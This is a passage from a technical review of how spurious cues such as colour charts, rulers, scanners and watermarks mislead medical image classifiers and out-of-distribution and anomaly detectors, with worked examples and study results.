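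The framework can find colours that affect the whole image. In a network trained on ISIC images, grouping the parts that predicted melanoma revealed one group that responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. A dermatologist would have to judge whether the tint is an artefact, since blue-grey can also be a sign of melanoma.

Pahde and colleagues also brightened some CheXpert X-rays of patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, to create a known cue. Grouping the images revealed the cue clearly, but grouping parts of the network did not. RRR could not correct it because brightness has no outline. The variant that edits only affected images was 81% accurate on normal X-rays and 76% accurate on a test set with brightness added in all classes. For an artificial black circle around skin lesions, the figures were 87% and 60%, so a considerable weakness remained. With every correction they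 tested, the network did better on the altered images than an uncorrected network, but these average accuracies could still hide a poor result for one diagnosis.

A search for unusual groups can miss a very common cue. Charts appear in nearly half of the benign ISIC images, so a network that uses them may do so routinely. The researchers recommend examining the typical groups too.

### Were the doubts of 2020 justified?

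In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues concluded that bias-removal methods were not ready for skin-lesion classifiers. They had used Learning Not to Learn against all seven artefacts at once. On their trap set, it raised the AUROC of a small network, ResNet18, from 0.447 to 0.514, still about chance. A larger network reached 0.545. Replacing the background with an average one raised ResNet18 to 0.624, but reduced its score on the dermoscopic images of the Interactive Atlas from 0.722 to 0.705.

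Unlearning raised ResNet18's AUROC on the Atlas from 0.722 to 0.760 for dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 for ordinary clinical photographs. The study highlights a larger gain on the clinical photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, but those two scores come from different network designs, so unlearning may not account for all of it.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei object that the study never tested the seven artefact classifiers separately, so one or two of them may have worsened the result. Their own success with ink and rulers supports this explanation, though they used easier images and tested one artefact at a time.

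The 0.74 that Bissoto and colleagues achieved in 2022 is more direct evidence against the doubts about correcting known artefacts, because it comes from the same kind of trap set with the same seven artefacts. They also used a larger training set, but the group had already tried unlearning with more data in 2020 and saw no improvement. The doubts therefore no longer hold in general.

However, the 2022 result is weaker evidence about coloured objects than it seems. In the strongest trap set, the correlation between rulers and malignancy reversed from 0.35 in training to −0.34 in testing. For coloured patches it was −0.06 in training and −0.32 in testing, so patches were associated with benign lesions in both. The correlation for ink reversed but was weak (0.10 and −0.11). The improvement therefore mainly shows that the method resists rulers, dark corners and hair. The most direct evidence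 on charts still comes from Nauta and colleagues, whose retrained classifier missed nearly half of the malignant lesions beside a chart.

### Choosing a correction

If the cue is known and has an outline, the developer should first try excluding the affected images or rebalancing them, since both take little effort. If too few images would remain, or if one diagnosis never occurs with the cue, inpainting is the better choice, with random inpainting in both classes. If clinics will keep using charts or ink, the training data should also include these objects beside lesions of every diagnosis. Finally, the developer should test the classifier by adding the object to images of lesions of each diagnosis and counting the errors at the clinical threshold.

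If the cue is known but affects the whole image, as with a lamp, stain or scanner, a label for each image's source is the most useful information. The developer can then rebalance the diagnoses within each source, and add a dependence penalty or adversarial unlearning if rebalancing is not enough. Colour constancy and colour jitter are worth trying because they need no labels, as long as the developer checks that they have not removed diagnostic colour. Testing on a source kept out of training shows whether the correction works on unfamiliar images.

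If the cue is unknown, a general method offers little protection. Bissoto and colleagues tested one that repeatedly switches off the features a network relies on most, forcing it to learn others. It needs no labels, but its AUROC on the trap set was 0.59, compared with 0.58 for ordinary training. A better approach is to search for the cue by counting diagnoses in each source and grouping images as in Reveal2Revise. Until they find it, developers can collect images from more sources and restrict the classifier to clinics where it has passed a test.

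## Detectors that inherit a colour cue from the classifier

If a classifier has linked colour charts to benign lesions, a chart in a strange image can raise the classifier's confidence and so cause a confidence-based detector to miss the image. Feature-based detectors can inherit the same problem, because the classifier's features may also contain information about the chart.

### How a chart makes a strange image look familiar

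The simplest confidence-based score is the *maximum class probability* (MCP), which Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use as their baseline. A classifier first calculates one number for each class, called a *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub>, … into probabilities that add up to 1, and the MCP is the largest of them:

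*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*f<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*f<sub>j</sub>*)

MCP = max<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*

The detector flags an image if its MCP is below a chosen threshold.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a classifier with two classes, benign and malignant, has learned to add 4 to the benign logit whenever it detects a chart. An unfamiliar skin condition provides no other evidence for either class.

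| Photograph of the unfamiliar condition | Benign logit | Malignant logit | MCP | Flagged at a threshold of 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a chart | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | No |
| Without a chart | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

Both photographs show the same condition, and the classifier knows equally little about it in each.

The chart also distorts the score of a familiar disease. If a melanoma's appearance adds 4 to the malignant logit, its MCP is 0.98 without a chart and 0.50 with one, so the detector flags it only with the chart. That flag is useful because the classifier gives both classes equal probability. But if a less typical melanoma adds only 1, the chart outweighs it, and the classifier wrongly predicts "benign" with a probability of 0.95 and the detector does not flag the image.

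Other confidence-based scores have the same weakness. The *energy score* uses log Σ exp(*f<sub>k</sub>*), where a higher value means a more familiar image. In the toy example it is 4.02 with the chart and 0.69 without it.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved a more general result for a simple linear model with two classes. If an image contains a cue but no evidence for either class, the predicted probability of the class that the cue favours is

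*P* = σ( *c* + log(η / (1 − η)) )

where *c* is the cue's contribution, η is that class's share of the training data, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>). With equal classes the logarithm is zero, and *c* = 4 gives the 0.98 of the toy example. A contribution of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a strong enough cue can produce any confidence below 1. The theorem shows that such images can exist, but not how often they occur.

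Under the formula, unequal class sizes can also raise the confidence. In the ISIC data used by Nauta and colleagues, 88.5% of the images are benign, so an image with no evidence would score 0.885 for "benign" before any chart raises the score.

### Strange images with and without the cue

Ming and colleagues distinguish two types of OOD image. A *spurious OOD* image contains a cue from the training data but none of the known classes, like the unfamiliar skin condition beside a chart. A *non-spurious OOD* image contains neither, like a brain scan given to a skin-lesion classifier. A spurious OOD image need not look like a known class. In one of their examples, the classifier is trained only on waterbirds and landbirds, and the spurious OOD image shows a boat on water.

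They trained classifiers on three datasets:

- *Waterbirds* consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The spurious OOD images are landscapes without birds.
- *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into grey hair and other hair. The cue is the person's sex, and the spurious OOD images show bald men.
- *ColorMNIST* consists of handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. The spurious OOD images show other digits on the same colours.

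The non-spurious images were mainly house numbers, textures and unrelated scenes.

The researchers varied the strength of the cue by changing how often it matched the label. At 50% in Waterbirds, half of the waterbirds were on water and half of the landbirds were on land, so the background did not predict the bird. At 90%, the background was a strong cue. They then set the detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the familiar images, and measured the *false positive rate*, here the share of OOD images that it also accepted as familiar. The table gives their results for the energy score, with the non-spurious rates averaged over three test sets.

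| Training data | Cue matches label | Spurious OOD accepted | Non-spurious OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 60% | 19% |
| Waterbirds | 70% | 74% | 37% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 74% | 51% |
| ColorMNIST | 50% | 5% | under 1% |
| ColorMNIST | 70% | 14% | under 1% |
| ColorMNIST | 90% | 30% | 8% |
| CelebA | 70% | 70% | 12% |
| CelebA | 80% | 71% | 14% |

The effect of the cue is clearest on the digits. On Waterbirds, the rise from 60% to 74% is less certain because the spurious rates had a standard deviation of 12 to 13 percentage points over only four training runs. The detector also accepted 60% of the empty landscapes when the background did not predict the class, so a familiar background can make an anomalous image hard to detect even when the background is not a spurious cue.

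The classifiers' predictions support the proposed mechanism. Although none of the scenes contained a bird, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". They also labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair".

Ming and colleagues also compared five detectors, but at only one cue strength per dataset: 90% for the digits, 70% for the birds and about 80% for the faces. ODIN is a confidence-based method that slightly alters each image before scoring it. The other two additions are feature-based. The *Mahalanobis* detector measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, giving less weight to features that vary widely among the training images. The *Gram* detector checks whether features occur together in unusual combinations. Each cell gives the share of spurious OOD images accepted, then the share of non-spurious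 ones.

| Detector | Type | Digits | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Confidence | 43% / 3% | 75% / 48% | 84% / 23% |
| ODIN | Confidence | 38% / 2% | 77% / 34% | 81% / 11% |
| Energy | Confidence | 30% / 8% | 74% / 37% | 71% / 14% |
| Mahalanobis | Feature | 15% / under 1% | 69% / under 1% | 79% / 2% |
| Gram | Feature | 4% / under 1% | 58% / under 1% | 81% / 3% |

The feature-based detectors caught nearly all the non-spurious images. They were also much better at finding unfamiliar digits on familiar colours, but they still accepted most of the empty landscapes and bald men.

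Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, varied the strength of the cue for both types of detector. As the cue grew stronger, the MCP became worse at detecting spurious OOD images and sometimes fell to chance or below. The Mahalanobis detector's performance changed less but was often poor, and on Waterbirds it could be worse than the MCP's. Their Mahalanobis detector used only the last hidden layer, whereas Ming and colleagues combined all the layers. Combining layers usually requires tuning on example OOD images, which a clinic may not have.

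### Training the classifier against the cue

If a detector inherits a shortcut from the classifier, correcting the classifier might also correct the detector. Ming and colleagues tried five training methods meant to make classifiers rely less on the background, including GroupDRO and forms of adversarial unlearning. On Waterbirds, these methods barely reduced the false positive rate for spurious OOD images, which was 74% without them and 71% to 74% with them.

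Zhang and Ranganath had more success with *reweighting*, which multiplies each training image's error by

weight = *p*(*y*) / *p*(*y* | *z*)

where *y* is the label and *z* is the cue. Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds, and 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds. A waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and a landbird on water gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Ninety waterbirds and ten landbirds then have a total weight of 50 each, so the water no longer predicts the bird.

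On Waterbirds with a 70% match, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC for spurious OOD images from 0.821 to 0.869, with standard errors of about 0.016 over four runs. The gain is moderate, but reweighting also improved the other confidence-based scores on most of the tasks.

To explain the earlier failures, Zhang and Ranganath say that the software Ming and colleagues used defined the groups by background alone. GroupDRO could then give more weight to all the birds on land, but not specifically to waterbirds on land, so the link between bird and background remained. Adversarial unlearning removes everything that predicts the background, which also removes information about the bird when the two are strongly linked.

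Reweighting does not take the cue out of the features. On Waterbirds with a 90% match, a simple model could predict the background from the reweighted classifier's features with an AUROC of 0.93, the same as without reweighting. For feature-based detectors, Zhang and Ranganath therefore added a penalty:

loss = reweighted error + λ × *I*(*z*; features, *y*)

Here *I* is the mutual information between the cue and the combination of features and label, and it is zero if the two are independent. The penalty lowered the AUROC for predicting the background to 0.74. It generally improved the Mahalanobis detector, but not on the paper's version of the coloured digits. The results for faces with a 90% match varied too much to be conclusive.

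The same penalty can harm a confidence-based detector. The researchers tested the reweighted 90% Waterbirds classifier on house numbers, a non-spurious OOD set. Adding the penalty lowered the MCP detector's AUROC from 0.963 to 0.698 but raised the Mahalanobis detector's from 0.985 to 1.000. A developer therefore has to choose the detector before choosing how to retrain the classifier.

For both methods, the developer must know the cue but doesn't necessarily have to label it. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image to represent the background worked about as well as using exact labels. This approach might suit skin photographs with the lesion in the centre, since charts and dark corners often lie near the edge. However, neither reweighting nor rebalancing can help with the original ISIC charts, because they never appear beside malignant lesions.

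The size of any improvement also depends on the dataset. When Zhang and Ranganath regenerated Waterbirds with different random seeds, the ordinary classifier's detection scores changed drastically. Their methods still generally helped, but a single version would have given a misleading estimate of how much they helped.

### Several reference points for each class

SPROD, a method that Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) present in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, requires neither retraining nor knowledge of the cue. It represents each class by one or more *prototypes*, which are averages of image features:

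1. Calculate the average features of each class, and use these averages as the initial prototypes.
2. Assign every training image to the nearest prototype. Within each class, separate the images that this classifies correctly from those it confuses with another class, and calculate a prototype for each group.
3. Move each image to the nearest prototype of its own class, and recalculate the averages.

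The detector scores a new image by its distance to the nearest prototype. The method assumes that images are often misclassified because they lack the usual cue or share a cue with another class, so the errors can reveal unlabelled groups.

A simplified example with two features, lesion appearance and chart, shows why this helps. Nine in ten benign images have a chart and lie at (0, 1), and the rest lie at (0, 0). All malignant images lie at (0.8, 0). The benign prototype is the average benign image, at (0, 0.9), so a benign image without a chart is 0.9 from its own prototype and 0.8 from the malignant one. An image of a strange condition with a chart, at (0.4, 1), is only 0.41 from the benign prototype. The detector would therefore rank the strange image as more familiar than a benign image without a chart.

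Step 2 gives the misclassified benign image its own prototype at (0, 0) and moves the other benign prototype to (0, 1). All the training images are now at a distance of zero and the strange image is at 0.4, so a threshold can separate them. Step 3 changes nothing here, but with real data it can move images that lack the usual cue out of the larger group, where step 2 had left them.

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 other detectors on spurious OOD images. They used Waterbirds, CelebA (this time with blond hair as the label), cars with misleading backgrounds and objects, animals in different surroundings, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The ImageNet test images contained only a cue, such as a bird feeder without the hummingbird. The table gives AUROCs and mean false positive rates for four of the detectors. KNN scores an image by its distance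 to nearby training images.

| Detector | Birds | Faces | Cars | Animals | ImageNet | Mean AUROC | Mean false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0.623 | 0.460 | 0.385 | 0.797 | 0.831 | 0.619 | 88.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.578 | 0.918 | 0.629 | 0.584 | 0.722 | 73.5% |
| KNN | 0.986 | 0.545 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 58.4% |
| SPROD | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.850 | 49.1% |

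SPROD had the best average, but it still accepted about half of the strange images, and 93.7% of those in the faces test. On the birds it was hardly better than KNN. MCP outperformed the Mahalanobis detector on the animals and ImageNet, which have many classes, so feature-based detectors are not always better.

These detectors used networks trained on everyday photographs, without further training on the task. Further training generally made detection worse on Waterbirds, especially for feature-based methods. A developer could therefore try computing the detector's features with a separate, unmodified network instead of the diagnostic classifier. That network would not have learned to associate the chart with benign lesions, but its features might lack the detail needed to recognise an unfamiliar disease.

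### What tests on medical images have found

Most of this evidence comes from images of birds, faces and digits. An unfamiliar disease can differ from a familiar one much more subtly than a landscape differs from a bird, so the percentages do not apply in clinics.

Berger and colleagues tested detectors on unfamiliar diseases in CheXpert X-rays. They trained one classifier to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, then gave it images of fractures. MCP had an AUROC of 0.678 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.580. They trained another classifier to distinguish lung opacity, an abnormally bright area of the lung, from pleural effusion, and gave it images of fractures or pneumonia. The two detectors' AUROCs were then 0.458 and 0.526, respectively, so neither did much better than chance (0.5).

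ODIN reached 0.841 and 0.862 in the same tests. It changes the pixels slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, on the assumption that this will raise it more for familiar images. All the X-rays came from the same hospital, so the strange images probably shared many background features with the familiar ones, as spurious OOD images do. But the researchers did not identify or vary a cue, so the poor MCP results may instead reflect how similar the diseases look.

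Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, isolated the effect of an artefact on a classifier's predictions. They trained classifiers on 90% of the artefact-free images in two collections: 1,403 skin photographs without rulers and 552 breast ultrasound images without annotations. The OOD images were 250 skin photographs with rulers and 228 annotated ultrasound images. They made a counterfactual of each OOD image by covering the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the same image, then compared the classifier's predictions for the two versions.

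Although the artefacts were absent from training, the classifier was as confident about some images with a ruler as it was about familiar images. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that an artefact may resemble a pattern the classifier has learned to associate with a diagnosis. They also cite a theoretical result that a common type of network can become highly confident about images far from its training data. A later section examines how the artefact's colour affects its detection.

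The researchers measured how well each detector separated images with the artefact from familiar ones, and wrong diagnoses from correct ones. The table gives the AUROCs for two network designs, ResNet18 and VGG16, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | MCP, ResNet18 | MCP, VGG16 | Mahalanobis, ResNet18 | Mahalanobis, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find images with rulers | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.769 | 0.725 |
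| Find wrong diagnoses, skin | 0.640 | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.578 |
| Find images with annotations | 0.558 | 0.524 | 0.771 | 0.725 |
| Find wrong diagnoses, ultrasound | 0.663 | 0.624 | 0.527 | 0.522 |

The MCP was close to chance at finding the artefacts, so they did not reliably lower the classifier's confidence, though this does not show that they usually raised it. The Mahalanobis detector found many more of the artefacts, but was barely better than chance at finding wrong diagnoses in the ultrasound images. On the skin photographs with ResNet18, the two detectors were almost equally good at finding wrong diagnoses. ODIN, the best method in the X-ray tests, scored only 0.646 and 0.520 on the rulers, even with settings tuned on images that contained them.

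A good score for finding errors can be misleading. Suppose a classifier labels a mole correctly only because there is a ruler beside it. In the scoring, this still counts as a correct diagnosis that the detector should accept. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded predictions with a low MCP, the remaining predictions were more accurate overall. But among the remaining images with artefacts, a larger share of the diagnoses were correct only because of the artefact.

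Discarding images with a poor Mahalanobis score removed more of the artefacts, but the remaining diagnoses were sometimes less accurate. The researchers therefore applied the Mahalanobis detector first and the MCP second. The remaining predictions were more accurate and artefacts influenced fewer of them, but the combined system rejected more images, which a doctor would then have to assess.

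## Detectors trained only on normal images

A detector trained only on normal images is given no diagnoses, so it cannot learn to associate colour charts with benign lesions. Colour can still cause errors, either because the normal images cover too narrow a range of colours or because of how the detector calculates its score.

### Three ways to score an image

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, divide the common designs into three families:

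- *Reconstruction.* An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on normal images, it should rebuild unfamiliar content badly. If *r*(*x*) is the reconstruction of image *x*, the score is ‖*x* − *r*(*x*)‖², the sum of the squared differences over all pixels.
- *Probability.* A generative model estimates how probable an image is, given the normal images it was trained on. The score is −log *p*(*x*), so improbable images score high.
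- *Distance from a centre.* A *one-class* detector uses a network φ that turns each image into a list of features, and places normal images close to a centre *c*. The score is ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖².

None of the formulas distinguishes a difference caused by disease from one caused by a lamp, a scanner or a shadow.

### Why a bright spot can outscore a lesion

A hypothetical image has only two pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One pixel shows a harmless bright spot, which the autoencoder blurs. The other shows a faint lesion, which the autoencoder correctly replaces with healthy tissue.

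| Pixel | Image | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless bright spot | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Faint lesion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The harmless spot scores nine times as high as the lesion, so any threshold low enough to flag the lesion also flags the spot. Removing the lesion perfectly does not help, because its error can then be no larger than its difference from healthy tissue.

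In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on MRI scans of 800 healthy young adults. They inserted a disc of uniform brightness into each test image and blurred the healthy original to imitate an autoencoder that removes the disc but loses some detail. They then used the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images to locate the disc.

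Even slight blurring made discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6 hard to find. The average brightness of the brain was 0.446, so this range includes ordinary tissue. Brighter discs were easier to find because few healthy pixels exceed 0.6. Texture made no difference. Discs whose pixels were shuffled at random, which destroys all anatomy but keeps the brightness values, were about as hard to detect as a uniform disc of average brightness.

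A more accurate autoencoder does not solve the problem. Meissen and colleagues trained several real networks and tested them on the images with the discs. The networks that reconstructed healthy tissue best also tended to reconstruct the discs, which removed the error needed to detect them. In a more extreme example from *What do we learn?* (2022), an autoencoder trained on chest X-rays could also reconstruct images that were not X-rays.

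These results help to explain why a method with no trained network located brain lesions better than several trained detectors. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) used this method in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, marking the brightest pixels in FLAIR scans, a type of MRI in which many lesions look white. A good score on such scans may therefore show only that a detector finds white objects.

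Newer detectors still miss many small lesions. *MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation of brain MRI detectors, tested three that use reconstruction error. Each detector found between 91.5% and 99.7% of the large lesions but at most 12 of the 165 small ones, and the three missed largely the same lesions. Most of the missed lesions scored above the median for the patient's healthy brain tissue but below the detection threshold. Larger errors on healthy tissue would produce this pattern, but lesion size was the strongest predictor of detection, so low contrast may not be the main cause.

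Meissen and colleagues suspect that the problem is milder in colour images, because reconstruction works well in industrial inspection. Colour does add information. The brown (130, 90, 60) and blue-grey (80, 100, 140) from the section on corrections have the same grey value, so replacing one with the other causes no error in greyscale. In colour, the squared error is 50² + 10² + 80² = 9,000 per pixel. However, a harmless mark in blue-grey ink would produce the same error as a blue-grey lesion.

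### When the background decides the probability

A probability model has to account for every pixel, and most pixels often belong to the background. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split an image into a background part *x<sub>B</sub>* and a semantic part *x<sub>S</sub>*, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, their log probabilities add up:

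log *p*(*x*) = log *p*(*x<sub>B</sub>*) + log *p*(*x<sub>S</sub>*)

Suppose that 900 of an image's 1,000 pixels show skin and 100 show a lesion. In a familiar image, the skin contributes −1,800 to the log-likelihood and the lesion −300, for a total of −2,100. In a second image, the lesion is unfamiliar and contributes −600, but the skin is smooth and evenly lit and contributes −1,350. The total is −1,950, so the model assigns a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar image than to the familiar one.

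Ren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a general pattern behind such results, in which simpler images, measured by how small a file they compress to, receive higher probabilities. A plain background may therefore make a medical image look normal to a detector.

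Ren and colleagues studied the problem most closely in DNA, training a model on sequences from known bacteria and testing whether it gave lower probabilities to sequences from unknown ones. The AUROC was only 0.626, because the probability depended heavily on the share of G and C letters in a sequence. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and it summarises a whole sequence much as average colour summarises an image.

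Their correction uses a second model, *p*<sub>0</sub>, trained on copies of the data in which random changes have destroyed the specific patterns but kept the general statistics. In most of their experiments, changing 10% to 20% of the positions worked well. The new score is the *likelihood ratio*:

LLR(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − log *p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

If both models give the background the same score, the background cancels out. In the skin example, suppose the second model gives the familiar lesion −500 and the unfamiliar one −650.

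| Image | Main model | Second model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lesion | −2,100 | −2,300 | 200 |
| Unfamiliar lesion on smooth skin | −1,950 | −2,000 | 50 |

The unfamiliar image now has the lower ratio, as it should. Ren and colleagues report that the method significantly improved detection on DNA and everyday image datasets, none of them medical.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) points out that the method requires both models to capture the background equally well and has two settings to tune. Ren and colleagues tune the rate of random changes on a few out-of-distribution examples, real or simulated. A further risk in medical use is that when a disease changes the general colour of the skin, as widespread inflammation does, the second model may capture that change too. The ratio would then cancel out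 part of the evidence for disease.

Another approach flags images whose probability is unusually high or unusually low. It would flag the smooth-skinned image if −1,950 is far enough from the average for normal images. But it would then also flag an image of a healthy patient with equally smooth skin.

### A new scanner looks like a lesion

A small change across a whole image can add more to an autoencoder's reconstruction error than a large change in one place. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a new scanner makes every pixel brighter by 0.1. If the autoencoder reproduces the old brightness, the squared error is 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. A lesion that covers 100 pixels and differs from healthy tissue by 0.5 adds 100 × 0.5² = 25.

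Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested this with real scans. They trained a *variational autoencoder*, which reconstructs an image and estimates its probability, on MRI scans of 653 healthy people from the CamCAN collection. They then tested it on BraTS, a collection of brain tumour patients' scans made with other scanners and settings. Only some BraTS slices show a tumour.

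The table gives AUROCs for two tasks. The first compares tumour-free BraTS slices with healthy CamCAN slices, so a score that responds only to lesions should have an AUROC near 0.5. The second compares tumour slices with healthy slices from both collections. The WAIC score combines the probability estimates of several models and lowers the result where they disagree.

| Score | Tumour-free slices, new scanner against old | Tumour slices against healthy slices |
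|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Probability estimate | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| WAIC | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The reconstruction error separated the two collections better (0.84) than it separated tumours from healthy tissue (0.72). The 0.72 probably overstates how well the detector finds tumours, since some of the healthy slices came from CamCAN and were easy to tell apart from any BraTS slice. The scanner may not fully explain the 0.84, because a tumour can also distort tissue in neighbouring slices that show no tumour.

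Heer and colleagues then tried *histogram matching*, a common correction that gives all scans the same distribution of brightness values. It raised the AUROC for tumours only from 0.72 to 0.74, and the reconstruction error still separated the two collections with an AUROC of 0.85. The scans must therefore have differed in more than their overall brightness.

They also tried to separate the two causes by how the error spreads. A lesion should concentrate the error in a small area, while a new scanner should spread it over the whole brain. To measure the spread, they used entropy:

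*H* = −Σ *r<sub>j</sub>* log *r<sub>j</sub>* / log *n*

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is pixel *j*'s share of the total error and *n* is the number of brain pixels. *H* is 0 if one pixel has all the error and 1 if every pixel has the same amount. The idea is sensible, but the AUROC for tumours was only 0.65, lower than for the plain reconstruction error.

### Weaknesses built into the score

A classifier's shortcuts usually come from spurious cues in its training data. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that an anomaly detector can use a wrong rule even without such a cue, because its structure prevents it from responding to the right features. They trained one detector from each family on the same normal images, including handwritten digits, and tested them on digits altered in 15 ways. The table gives the AUROCs for three of the alterations. Their probability model is a kernel density estimator, which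 scores an image by its distances to the training images.

| Alteration | Probability model | Autoencoder | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Fog | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Only the digit's edges remain | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The one-class detector usually rated the brightened digits as more normal than the unaltered ones. Its features came from a network trained to recognise letters, which depends little on brightness. Such a network compresses some of the differences between images, so an anomaly made up of those differences can disappear from its features. Brightening and fog also reduce contrast, which may have weakened the features and moved them closer to the centre.

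A perfect AUROC can also hide a wrong rule. Reducing a digit to its edges turns its interior from white to black. The autoencoder detected every such image, but heatmaps showed that its score came from the contours and ignored the change from white to black. The probability model has a different weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues show that with many pixels its score is approximately

‖*x* − *x̄*‖² + a constant

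where *x̄* is the average training image. On photographs of damaged wood, the grain differed so much from the average that it dominated the score, while the small holes that were the actual defects contributed little.

The three detectors had the same training images but failed in different ways, which supports the claim that their structure is responsible. However, the study did not vary the training images, and its heatmaps are imperfect. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a large benchmark, supports the claim more directly because most of the detectors it tested did not improve with more training data.

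Kauffmann and colleagues standardised the three detectors' scores and averaged them so that one detector could compensate for another's weakness. On photographs of industrial products, the combination relied less on irrelevant pixels than the one-class detector did, but its AUROC was lower and its heatmaps still matched the true defects poorly.

### A watermark learned from the data

Other wrong rules do come from the data. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) trained a one-class detector to treat horses as anomalous and a large collection of other photographs as normal. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark in the lower left corner. The detector's heatmaps highlighted the watermarks more than the horses, and also highlighted fences and the bars that horses jump over.

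This detector was trained on horse images labelled as anomalies as well as normal images. It could therefore learn to use the watermark as a cue, just as a classifier can learn to use a chart in its training data. The researchers did not remove the watermarks to measure how many detections depended on them.

In the same study, Liznerski and colleagues trained a second detector with acorns as the normal class and unrelated photographs as anomalies. It tended to treat green and brown areas as normal and other colours, such as the red of a barn or the white of snow, as anomalous. It did not rely on colour alone, because it flagged a green caterpillar and accepted an acorn on a red background.

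The way to fix a wrong rule depends on where it came from. If it came from the data, the developer can remove the watermark, add images of horses without one and add normal images that contain one. Similarly, a detector trained on scans from only one machine needs healthy scans from others. If the weakness is built into the anomaly score, more images may change little, and the developer has to choose features that respond to the missing property, calculate the score differently or add a second detector. Developers can test which applies by retraining on more varied normal images. If the false alarms or missed lesions persist, the score is the more likely cause.

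### Shared text and a change of software

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended this work to foundation models and to changes that occur after deployment. Their first experiment used a COVID-19 X-ray dataset that, like some of those DeGrave and colleagues examined, combined an older archive of negative images with a newer collection. The newer collection had 342 positive and 193 negative images. They trained a classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on radiology images and their captions.

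The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was correct on every image from the archive but only 75.2% accurate on the newer collection, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images (40%). The 40% is a rough estimate because there were so few of these images.

To find the cause, the researchers used heatmaps to see which parts of two images made their features similar. Pairs of COVID-19 images were similar partly because both contained text. PubMedCLIP had been trained to match images with captions, and text in an image helps with that task, so the model had learned to favour text before anyone chose a diagnostic task for it. The experiment tested a classifier, but an anomaly detector that measures distances between the same features could have the same problem.

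As a repair, the researchers removed the features that responded most to text. They tested this on CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP derives, using photographs of trucks. Adding a logo to every photograph reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%, and the repair restored it to 85.0%. They did not report testing the repair on the X-rays.

The second experiment tested two anomaly detectors on photographs of five industrial products. One scored each photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance to the most similar training images. The other, PatchCore, compared the features of small patches. The researchers then changed only the software that shrinks the photographs, replacing a crude method with one that produces smoother images. As a repair, they blurred every image before scoring it. The table gives F1 scores.

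| Detector | Original software | New software | New software, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between pixels | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The share of defects that the pixel-based detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the new images were better. Its score had depended partly on fine, irrelevant noise. The smoother images had less of it, so all the scores fell, and many defective products no longer reached the threshold. A hospital that updates its imaging software could have the same problem even if its patients don't change.

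Blurring suited these products, but in a medical image it could erase small lesions. It also does not remove a tint, because a tint is the same across the whole image.

### What studies of skin images have tested

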